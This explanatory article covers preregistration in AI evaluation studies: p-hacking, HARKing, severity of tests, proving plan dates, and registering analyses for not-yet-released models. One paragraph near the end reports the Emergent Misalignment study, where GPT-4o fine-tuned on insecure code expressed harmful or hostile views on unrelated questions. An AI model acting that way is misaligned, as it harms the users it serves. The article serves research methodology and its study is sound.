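# Preregistering predictions in AI evaluation studies and reporting the ones that fail

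## What a preregistered prediction is and why its date matters

An AI evaluation study measures how well an AI system performs a set of tasks. The system may be a language model that answers questions, or an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Engineering guidance from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines a task as one test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at the task, and a transcript as the complete record of a trial. Anthropic's engineers run several trials of each task because outputs vary from run to run. A judge, either a person or a language model, scores the outputs using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A language model in this role is called an LLM (large language model) judge. Most studies then compare scores, for instance between two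 models, or between one agent with and without some addition.

Preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, methods and analyses that researchers make before the results exist. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers enter their plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it, and then follow it as closely as they can. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes a stricter definition by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues. It requires a complete description of the planned analyses, including which test results would count against the prediction, and proof that the researchers wrote it without access to the data.

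Preregistration comes from medicine. A clinical trial measures many outcomes, and a sponsor who chooses among them after seeing the data can often find one that improved. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors urged journals to publish only registered trials. Psychologists adopted the idea later, after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In the best known of these projects, from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). AI researchers took it up later still. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language processing in 2021, they found four that mentioned preregistration. In *Towards Best Practices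 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requested comments on a draft guide by March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### An invented study

In this invented example, an agent completes 40% of its tasks, and its developers predict that a new tool they have built will raise that to 55%. They plan to run the agent with and without the tool, have a judge score every output by the same rubric, and apply a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level. A one-sided test here checks only for a rise in completion, and the 5% level means the test has a 5% chance of passing if the tool makes no difference.

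The claim about task completion is the primary prediction, which is the registered claim (or stated set of claims) that decides whether the study's hypothesis has support. A registered decision rule turns the result into a verdict, such as "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The developers may also name secondary metrics in advance, such as how long the agent takes or how many steps it needs. These add information but don't affect the verdict.

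The registered test is a confirmatory analysis because the developers fixed it before the data could influence it. If somebody then reads the transcripts and notices that the tool helped mainly on long tasks, that is an exploratory analysis, which suggests a hypothesis for a later study but does not test it. Any decision the developers make after seeing the results is post hoc.

Now suppose that the agent completes only 44% of its tasks with the tool and the primary test fails. The developers could drop some awkward tasks, loosen the rubric, rerun the failed trials, and stop once the test passes. Adjusting the analysis in this way until it reaches statistical significance is called p-hacking. Or they could claim in the paper's introduction that they had always expected the tool to help on long tasks. This is called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", and it is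 misleading because the developers pretend that the hypothesis came first. It would be acceptable to report the same finding if they labelled it "exploratory".

Researchers can arrive at the result they wanted without acting in bad faith, because every study contains researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices that someone can vary until a wanted result appears. Studies of language models contain many of these, including the model version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting and the rule for handling refusals. Vaccaro points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so expense doesn't limit researchers as it does in studies with human participants. She ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that came just before it, and tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. The measured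 effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different families, found anchoring in all of them, and presented this as a robustness check.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on the use of language models to label data, distinguishes the risk of a false conclusion from its feasibility. The risk is the probability that a reasonable configuration, picked at random, leads to a false conclusion. A false conclusion is feasible if at least one reasonable configuration leads to it. A researcher who fixes one configuration without seeing results faces only the risk, but one who keeps searching can reach a false conclusion whenever it is feasible, which is a much easier condition to meet.

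### What a passed test is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much the search costs. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, write the odds that an effect is real, given that the test passed, as

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the effect is real ÷ chance of a pass if it is not).

The first chance in the bracket is the test's power and the second is its significance level. Suppose the invented study has enough trials for 80% power if the tool works as predicted. The bracket is then 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. A reader who gave the tool a 20% chance of working beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it 80% (odds of 4 to 1).

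Suppose instead that the developers measured five things and reported whichever came out best. If the tool does nothing and the five metrics are independent, each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no improvement, and the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, about 77%. In the other 23% of cases, the developers have a false success to report. If the tool improves all five metrics, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Testing five metrics therefore raises the chance of a false success proportionally far more than the chance of detecting a real effect, and the factor falls to 0.9997 ÷ 0.226, about 4.4. If the tool improves only one of the five, the factor is lower still, about 3.7.

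| Probability before the study | After one fixed test passes (×16) | After the best of five passes (×4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 33% |
| 20% | 80% | 52% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% |

The 23% false-pass rate for five metrics assumes they are independent, which is close to the worst case. Metrics from the same transcripts tend to rise and fall together, which puts the rate between 5% and 23%. But five is a modest number of attempts. With twenty independent ones, the rate is 64%, and a pass can multiply the odds by no more than about 1.6. The published sentence ("the tool produced a significant improvement") is the same in every case, so a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which factor to apply.

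The factor of 16 applies when all we know is that the test passed, because it averages over narrow passes and overwhelming ones. Knowing the exact p-value (the probability, if there were no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one) changes the answer. Bayarri and colleagues give an upper limit on the strength of evidence for a given p, 1 ÷ (−e·p·ln p), which holds under reasonable assumptions and is about 2.5 at p = 0.05. A fixed test that only just passes is therefore weaker evidence than its design suggests. They add that the problem is milder when nobody had reason to think the effect might be exactly zero, but a new tool could easily make no difference.

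Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested whether a hand-picked false result carries over to the next model released. They built two tasks in which the effect was absent. In one, language models classified peer reviews as AI-written or not, but all the reviews dated from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, the models picked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with no diet intervention in between. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models and noted each case in which a configuration produced a false effect (at least 3% of reviews labelled as AI-written, or the second day chosen at least 53% of the time). When they tried the same configuration on the next model, the false effect failed to carry over in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7%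 on the second. In the preregistered part of the experiment, it failed to carry over in six of seven cases.

That is good evidence that selected results are fragile, but roughly a quarter of the false effects survived. Some prompts bias the results for one model after another, and preregistering a prediction does not correct that bias.

### Prediction and accommodation

The arithmetic above depends on the assumption that how researchers chose a test affects what its result means. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They call evidence a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if the theory's author already had it. They disagree about whether a prediction supports the theory more than an accommodation does.

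John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought that predicting data in advance did not in itself add support to a hypothesis. Keynes wrote in 1921 that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out his reasoning. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that ground supports the hypothesis, whereas a lucky guess gains no support from having been made early. Colin Howson added a counterexample to the view that data can never support a hypothesis built to fit them. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the draws, the data support that hypothesis very well even though it was built from them.

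The statistical version of this position is the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a hypothesis only through the probability that the hypothesis assigns to them. In the invented study, the claim that the agent completes 55% of tasks with the tool assigns the same probability to the observed scores whether the developers wrote down "55%" in March or thought of it in June. Optional stopping, the habit of checking the data and collecting more until the test passes, doesn't matter under this principle either. It can invalidate a p-value, but Bayarri and colleagues show that it doesn't change the ratio of likelihoods. The stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under both hypotheses, so the constant cancels.

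Those who think the date matters often begin with Patrick Maher's thought experiment, which is also in the encyclopedia entry. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 turn out right. Most people would trust the second person about the last toss. Guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is so improbable that this person very likely has a method that works, while reciting known results is no evidence of a method.

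Mayo's answer is more directly useful to someone reading an evaluation. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed the test if it were false. Developers who will report the best of five metrics have a 23% chance of announcing success for a useless tool. Those who will keep adjusting until something passes have a chance close to 100%, so their success is little evidence that the tool works. On stopping rules, Mayo accepts that the Bayesian assessment may stay the same, but replies that the probability of reaching it by mistake goes up and that a method that ignores this is missing something.

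Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, bases his case for preregistration on the idea that its goal is to let other people judge how severe a test was. In a blog excerpt from the article (2019), he remarks that a mental note of the plan would be enough if the aim were only to avoid fooling oneself. The written record should state which results would count against the prediction. A narrow prediction makes for a harder test than a wide one, much as hitting the bullseye is more impressive than hitting the board.

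Registered predictions about language models sometimes fail. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, fixed the direction and expected size of each headline claim after work on a development set, then scored a separate test set once. Some claims held. One effect that measured +0.22 on the development data came out at −0.01 on the test data, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.09, and the paper lists that claim as failed. Without the separate test, the paper could easily have reported the +0.22 as a headline result.

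Under the severity argument, a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can still be well tested. Mayo's example is a class average, calculated from the students' test scores and then proposed as a hypothesis. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet it would hardly have fitted them if it were false. For the same reason, a DNA match found by searching a whole database can be strong evidence, provided errors are rare enough. So on her account, setting a prediction down early is one way to make its test severe. If the prediction is dated late, readers have reason to ask how the analysis came about.

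*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, contains a borderline case. The researchers registered one prediction, 0.435 give or take 0.03, before the main experiment. They calculated more predictions after the group experiments, using only measurements of single agents, and state plainly that they had not registered these. John Worrall, who denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, would ask whether the calculation needed the group results. According to the paper, it did not. Someone concerned with how severely a prediction was tested could also accept the later predictions if the calculation left no room for choices, but would want to check, because nothing dated before the experiment shows which other calculations the researchers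 might have tried.

According to Robin Collins, a critic of predictivism, "all sides to the debate agree" that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that it does so when readers cannot inspect two theories in full and compare how well each balances fit against simplicity. Successful prediction is then a sign that the author did not tailor the theory too closely to the noise in the data. If readers can make that comparison, it makes no difference which scientist predicted the data and which accommodated them. Readers of evaluation studies can almost never make it, because they see one prompt, one rubric and one metric and have to guess what else the researchers tried.

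A follower of the likelihood principle also has reason to want the registration, because the four metrics that the developers left out are data, and nobody can weigh data that is missing from the paper. Richard Royall, a defender of the likelihood approach whom Mayo quotes, accepts that the probability of misleading evidence matters when planning a study but denies that it matters when interpreting the results. He and Mayo would therefore still disagree if the developers published all five metrics and only one showed an improvement. Royall would interpret that result from its own data, together with whatever the other four show about the tool. Mayo would first ask how often a search through five metrics produces at least one success by chance, and would count the result as weaker if the developers had not chosen that metric beforehand.

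## Deciding whether to preregister and how to prove the date

Some evaluations are not worth preregistering. Van Miltenburg and colleagues exempt exploratory research. If the developers in the invented study read fifty transcripts to find out why their agent fails, they have no prediction to register.

Routine leaderboard runs gain little from preregistration for a different reason. Someone else has already chosen the tasks, the metric and usually the settings, so the person who runs the benchmark has few choices left to exploit. If the developers run their agent on the same tasks every Monday to check that an update hasn't broken anything, the script they reuse each week already does most of what a registered plan would. Preregistration becomes more useful when they base a claim on those runs, because they might report only the benchmark on which their agent did best, or allow it more attempts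 than its competitors had.

Even with a fixed dataset and a fixed model, researchers can still choose what to predict. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how far posts spread on social media. Researchers who ask whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can report an accuracy close to 100%, because very few posts get that many and a model that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. If they ask how many re-posts each post will get, their model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the accuracy figure and present it as a success.

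Preregistration is most useful when other people will act on the result and the researchers could easily have obtained a different one. Vaccaro argues that different results are unusually easy to obtain in behavioural experiments on AI agents, because these experiments are as cheap as benchmark runs but far less standardised.

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation crossed nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 combinations. On her index, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the models' scores ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. She presents this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring. The range overstates the danger somewhat, because she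 counts each question as a separate experiment, while a careful study would average over several. But a researcher who averaged over questions would still have nine models and three system prompts to choose from.

### Objections to registering

John Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated participants, made the best-known objection to preregistering such experiments in 2023. In the passage that Vaccaro quotes, they argue that preregistration suits ordinary experiments because those have high fixed costs. When an experiment costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds, they find it "hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro argues that the low cost is a reason to preregister, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She compares these experiments with systematic reviews of published studies, which anyone can redo at almost no cost.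 Reviewers can still choose which studies to include and which outcomes to count, and registering reviews in advance, on registries such as PROSPERO, is now widely endorsed.

If an experiment is inexpensive to run, readers can check it by rerunning published code, and Vaccaro agrees that researchers should publish theirs. But the code reproduces only the configuration the researchers kept and doesn't show the fifteen prompts they abandoned. Someone who reruns it will get the same result and may take this as confirmation, even though the researchers chose that configuration because it gives that result. A sceptical reader could try other prompts, and if several independent groups did so, their results would be better evidence than any registration. Vaccaro doubts that this will happen often. Reviewers work to tight deadlines and many alternative runs become expensive, whereas the original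 researchers already know what they tried.

Others fear that preregistration would discourage accidental discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still report a surprise if they label it as one, and that a labelled surprise that later passes a registered test is more convincing than a finding researchers claim to have expected. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) and one against. The opponent cites a 2019 study which found that a multilingual language model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structure, and he doubts that the researchers could have foreseen which comparison would matter. The advocate answers that such work is exploratory and needs no registration. The opponent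 replies that if registered papers come to look more trustworthy, supervisors will steer their students towards safe, confirmatory projects even though exploratory ones are still allowed. The advocate would welcome that shift. Labelling surprises doesn't answer the opponent's objection, which is about which studies people choose to do.

The dialogue also includes an argument that preregistration could increase p-hacking, because researchers who have publicly predicted success may feel that their reputation depends on it and interpret the results accordingly. This is plausible for the developers of the invented tool, who would look foolish if they publicly predicted a 15-point rise and found 4. A registered decision rule limits this risk by leaving them little to interpret, but they may still be tempted to depart from the plan without saying so.

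Another objection is that any single configuration is arbitrary. If the developers register one prompt and the tool helps, readers still don't know whether it would help with another. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests registering a set of models and prompts, together with the rule for combining the results. For example, the developers could name three prompts and predict the average improvement across them, and they would then have to report the results for all three.

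Søgaard and colleagues propose, as a compromise, requiring registration only where a false positive could do serious harm, as in legal and medical decision support. Elsewhere in NLP, they argue, experiments are quick to repeat, mistakes are soon corrected, and stricter checks would cause researchers to miss real effects along with false ones. This is a sensible criterion for AI evaluations too. If developers only want to know whether a tool deserves another week of work, a false positive wastes that week. If a hospital will rely on the result, or a company will use a similar test to decide whether a model is safe to release, the harm from an error far outweighs the effort of writing a plan. The argument about missed effects is weaker, at least for a registered plan with a properly sized test, because researchers can still explore freely after reporting the registered result.

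### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Journals in several fields now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the research plan before the study begins. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers by checking whether the first hypothesis in each paper was supported. The figures usually cited from the study are that it was supported in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers.

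Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute before and after 2000, when registration became the rule. As their results are usually reported, 17 of 30 earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, while 2 of 25 later ones (8%) did.

Both differences are large and in the direction that advocates would predict, but both comparisons are observational. Psychologists may choose to write a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat someone else's study, and in either case more of their predictions would fail even if the format had no effect. The heart trials took place in different decades. Standard care improved over that time, so new treatments had less room to do better, and other rules about running and reporting trials changed as well.

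Filing a plan on a website might also produce a much smaller change than the psychology comparison suggests. A registered report restricts the analysis and guarantees publication, but a website entry doesn't guarantee publication. Many of the failures missing from ordinary journals may come from studies that researchers never managed to publish, or never tried to. There is even less evidence on whether preregistration increases readers' trust in research. Søgaard and colleagues found only one study of this, which they describe as underpowered.

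Hofman and colleagues tried a two-stage preregistration form for machine learning on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students defined the problem, the data and the metric before they trained a model, and described the finished model before they tested it. The form restrained some of them. One student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would have been better, but kept to the registered one. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to a choice, and they judged that without the form some would have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six students described going back to the test data, which would have made any later score unreliable unless they reported the reuse. The study had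 six participants and no comparison group, so it mainly shows that researchers can fill in the form without understanding why it matters.

### Ways to prove the date

If the developers decide to register, they need to convince an outsider that the plan is as old as they claim. The methods for doing this differ in who supplies the date.

The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted websites date each entry. Developers can keep an entry private until they publish, which protects them from competitors but also lets them file several plans and show only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. With a registered report, reviewers have also read the plan and may have corrected it.

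Software developers often keep their plans in Git, a program that stores dated snapshots, called commits, of files. The date comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything or rewrite the history later. A commit in a private repository is therefore useful to the team but gives anyone else almost no proof of when the plan was written. It becomes better evidence if the team publishes the repository straight away and other people copy it.

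Developers can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, without revealing it, by publishing a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. The developers post the hash somewhere public that dates its posts, and release the file when the study is over. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the plan is short enough to guess, the developers should add random text before computing the hash. They must also keep the exact file, because even saving it in a different format will change the hash.

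To get a trusted timestamp, the developers send the hash of their plan to a timestamping service, which adds the time and digitally signs both. They don't have to post anything publicly, but this also means nobody can see how many other plans they had stamped.

| Form | What it proves to an outsider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Reviewers approved this plan before the authors submitted results | Whether the authors had already run the study |
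| OSF or AsPredicted entry | The website held this plan on that date | Earlier runs, and other entries that are still private |
| Private commit | Very little, since the author controls the date | Nearly everything, including the date |
| Published hash | This exact file existed when the hash appeared | Earlier runs, and hashes of other plans |
| Trusted timestamp | This exact file existed when the service signed it | Earlier runs, and any number of other stamped plans |

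For most evaluations, a public OSF entry is the simplest choice. If the developers can't publish the test tasks, for instance because a company might train its next model on them, they can post the plan openly and add a hash of the task file.

### Why a date does not rule out an earlier run

All of these methods show that a document existed by a certain time, but not what the researchers had done before then. This matters less in a clinical trial because, as Søgaard and colleagues point out, there is an obvious deadline, when the first patient is assigned to a treatment. Recruiting patients also leaves records that other people hold. A study of a language model that is already on sale has no such starting point. The researchers could have run the whole study in an afternoon before registering it, and only they and the model's supplier would have any record of it.

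Vaccaro proposes that researchers declare how many prompts and models they tried during development, whether early results shaped their hypotheses, and that they have not begun collecting data. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a written declaration makes lying riskier, especially if they must also share their raw outputs. An honest declaration also lets readers see how much researchers tried before writing the plan.

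The harm a private search does depends on what produced the lucky result. Suppose the tool is useless and its developers privately try it with five prompts. As with five independent metrics, they have a 23% chance of a false success. When a prompt passes, they register it and run the study again. If the first pass came from random variation between runs, the registered run has only the ordinary 5% chance of passing, and the registration has worked. But if it came from a few tasks that happened to suit that prompt in combination with the tool, the registered run will probably pass too, because it uses the same tasks.

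To remove that kind of luck, the developers need to introduce something they could not have searched over, such as new tasks or, in many cases, a new model.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol for the second option. Researchers first finish their procedure on current models, trying as many versions as they like. They then register the full procedure and a rule defining which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it. They can't have tuned the procedure to that model, because nobody outside the company that built it could use it when they registered.

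A vague eligibility rule would let researchers reject a model whose results they disliked. Thomas and colleagues recommend a rule precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies. It can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark score or the share of unusable answers, and it should state what happens if a company launches a new family. For their own test, they accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small and specialised versions, as well as any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time.

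Their main evidence is the experiment with 11 configurations and 20 models. Their mitigation rates (the shares of false effects that failed to carry over) rest on fairly few cases: 17 of 23 in the peer-review task (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 32 of 44 in the food-diary task (72.7%, 58.2% to 83.7%). The rate stayed at 60% or more when they assumed a researcher deliberately registered the most promising configuration, and at 50% or more when they considered each company's models separately, though some of those groups were very small.

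In the published results for the food diaries, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) showed a false effect. Configurations that had produced one on the previous model did so again 27% of the time, so an earlier false effect barely raised the chance of another. In the peer-review task, false effects appeared in about 12% of all combinations but carried over in 26% of cases, so some configurations kept part of their bias from one model to the next.

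The protocol therefore lowers the chance of a false result towards what it would be if the researcher had chosen a configuration blindly. That chance can still be high. In the food-diary task it was high partly because Thomas and colleagues set the threshold for a false effect at 53%, when the true value was 50%. A one-sided test on 100 items at the 5% level would have required 59%. Only two results in the task reached 59%, and in both cases the next model's result was below it. With a threshold as low as 53%, chance alone will produce many false effects, and most of them will disappear on the next model regardless of the protocol.

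The registered part of the experiment, in which six of seven false effects failed to carry over, compared only one pair of models. Thomas and colleagues filed their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, followed on 31 March. They compared it with the model released just before it, GPT 5.4. The one false effect that carried over came from a food-diary configuration with the randomness setting turned up. The researchers disclose that GPT 5.4 was a late addition, missing from the registration's list of pilot models. The result doesn't depend on GPT 5.4, because five configurations had produced a false effect on the model before it, GPT 5.3, and none of those effects carried over to Grok 4.20.

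To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries to create true differences of known size. The next model detected these about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for the next eligible release was about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still showed a false effect with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search across configurations would have found it.

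The experiment covered only two tasks, each with 100 two-choice items, so it doesn't show how well the protocol would work for an agent that spends an hour writing software. The protocol also relies on researchers having no early access to the next model. The developer's staff and invited outside testers can use a model before release, so for them the eligibility rule would have to exclude any model they had already used.

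The protocol works well for claims about language models in general, or about a method that should work on many of them, but poorly for claims about one named model. If the developers in the invented study want to know whether the tool helps the agent they already sell, they can't find out by testing the tool on next month's model. The new model might complete 60% of the tasks without the tool, which would make a predicted rise from 40% to 55% meaningless. If the tool didn't help the new model, they couldn't tell whether it had never worked or had worked only on the old one.

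If the claim is about a named model, the developers can keep the model and change the tasks. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following a promising result with a second, registered study on a new test set. The developers could ask someone outside the team to write the new tasks and withhold them until the plan is public. This takes more work than waiting ten days for a release, but it tests the claim they want to make.

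### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies have so far only made recommendations. The US standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The guide covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST doesn't mention preregistration in its announcement, but it invited readers to point out important practices missing from the draft.

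The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, goes a little further in *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guide for independent evaluators. The guide describes preregistration as "considered best practice" for AI evaluations, but only in the list of terms at the end, and does not include it among the steps evaluators should follow. Its definition is also looser than the usual one. It requires evaluators to document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model, but not to file anything with a registry, so an outsider would have no way to check the date. By contrast, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, an evaluation protocol intended especially for small and medium-sized teams, makes preregistration a regular part of the process, partly so that readers can see whether the analysis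 led the team to revise its goals.

The network's main guide does require some of the same practices under other names. Evaluators should state what they want to measure before they begin, and record every change to a prompt or setting, with its reason and effect. They should also divide their tasks into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning the setup, and the remaining 20% to 30% for a final run, which they should not look at beforehand. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, but they would suit the invented study poorly, because a pool of 100 tasks would leave at most 30 for the registered test. With one trial per task in each condition, a standard comparison of two proportions would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 55%.

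## Writing the primary prediction and its decision rule

If the developers of the invented tool register the prediction "the tool helps", they can hardly fail. Even if the agent completes no more tasks than before, they can still claim success if it finishes them faster, does better on the long ones, or improves once they switch to another model. To be usable, a primary prediction must be specific enough that a stranger with only the registration and the raw data can tell whether it held.

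### What the developers have to fix

Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments with AI agents has fields for most of the choices that could change the result. Researchers enter the exact identifier of the model ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4") and the date they used it, because suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name. If the developers ran the agent without the tool in March and with it in April, and the supplier improved the model in between, the improvement would look like an effect of the tool. To prevent this, they can do the runs with and without the tool in random order over the same few days. Naming the version also stops them from trying another model after a bad result and reporting only that one.

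Researchers copy their prompts into the template word for word, because small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour. In the invented study, the two prompts can't be identical because the agent needs instructions for the new tool. If the developers also add "check your work before you finish", that sentence might raise completion even if the tool is useless. A reader can notice this only if both prompts are on record.

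The decoding settings control how a model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Developers who don't fix the temperature in advance can try three values and keep the best, which raises a useless tool's chance of passing from 5% to as much as 14%. The inference budget is the number of words, steps or minutes the agent may use. An agent allowed 100 steps with the tool but only 50 without it may complete more tasks because of the extra steps.

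Retries can do more damage than any of these. Suppose the tool has no effect and the agent completes 40% of its tasks in both arms. If the developers rerun each failed task once, but only in the arm with the tool, and the attempts are independent, completion in that arm rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. They may not think of this as cheating, because new tools often crash at first and rerunning a crashed task seems reasonable.

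The developers could also exclude the crashes. Say the agent completes 55 of 137 tasks in each arm, and 30 of the failures with the tool are crashes. If the developers drop those 30, arguing that a crashed tool could not have helped, completion with the tool becomes 55 out of 107, or 51%, and the test passes with p = 0.04. The same problem arises with refusals and garbled answers. A plan can count them as failures, exclude them or allow a retry, but the developers have to choose before they know which option favours the tool.

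The choice of test questions can change the size of a result. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful or hostile views. The effect also appeared on a separate set of preregistered questions, but the figure there was about 6%. A prediction of "at least 10%" would therefore have passed on the first set and failed on the second. Neither figure is the model's true rate of misalignment, because some questions leave far more room for alarming answers than others. But the researchers chose the preregistered questions before seeing the model's answers to them, so those answers could not have influenced the choice.

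The registration should specify the statistical test just as precisely. If the agent completes 55 of 137 tasks without the tool and 69 with it, a one-sided test gives p = 0.045 and a two-sided test gives p = 0.09. Developers who registered only "a significance test at 5%" can choose between the two after seeing the data. If they also left out the 5% threshold, they could call a p-value of 0.09 "marginally significant".

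The template also has a field for the pilot history, which in the invented study matters for the 40% as well as for the tool. Developers often build a test set from tasks their agent has failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the agent will complete more of the tasks next time even if nothing has changed. If the developers took the 40% from a pilot and ran only the arm with the tool, they would credit the tool with this increase, so they need to measure the 40% again.

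Researchers sometimes have good reason to adjust a study after a pilot, and Vaccaro allows this if they register the rule for the adjustment. In her example, they lengthen the context if accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The developers could do the same, as long as the rule depends on how the agent does without the tool. A rule that depended on the difference between the arms would let them search for tasks on which the tool looks good.

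### Forms a prediction can take

The least demanding prediction gives only a direction, such as that the tool raises completion. The larger the study, the smaller the observed rise needed to pass. With 137 runs in each arm, the rise has to be about 10 percentage points, but with 5,000 runs in each, 2 points would be enough, and a tool that adds 2 points may not be worth maintaining.

To rule out a trivial success, the developers can predict a minimum effect, such as a rise of more than 5 points, and test the result against 5 instead of zero. This takes more runs. If the true rise is 15 points, they need about 300 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of passing. If they try to avoid the extra runs by requiring an observed rise of at least 15 points, the rise they expect, a tool that adds exactly 15 points will fail about half the time, however many runs they do.

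A point prediction names a value and a tolerance, such as 55% completion with the tool, plus or minus 5 percentage points. It is a harder test than predicting only the direction of an effect, but the tolerance has to allow for noise. With 137 runs, even if the true completion rate were exactly 55%, the observed rate would fall outside that range about a quarter of the time.

In 2026 the Marin project, which trains language models in public at an organisation called Open Athena, made a point prediction of training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252, for a model with 129 billion parameters. According to a summary on the website that carried Liang's post, the team beat its prediction, meaning the loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026)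 puts the result within 1% of the registered value. Together these imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.252.

When a model does better than predicted, whether the prediction failed depends on what the team claimed. If the team claimed the model would be at least as good as predicted, a lower loss confirms the claim. Liang gives a different aim, which is to know how good a model will be before training it. For that purpose, the team's formula is as wrong when the loss is below the prediction as when it is the same distance above.

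The prediction also needs a stated tolerance. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the project's smaller models, reports an error of under 0.2% for an earlier preregistered forecast. A 0.2% tolerance around 2.252 runs from about 2.2475 to 2.2565, so a result could be within 1% of the prediction and still be well outside that range. A 1% tolerance is also less precise than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as models grow and a team may need a good deal of extra computing to lower it by 1%. The team would have settled both the tolerance and which misses count by registering "2.252, give or take 0.2%, and a miss on either side counts against the formula".

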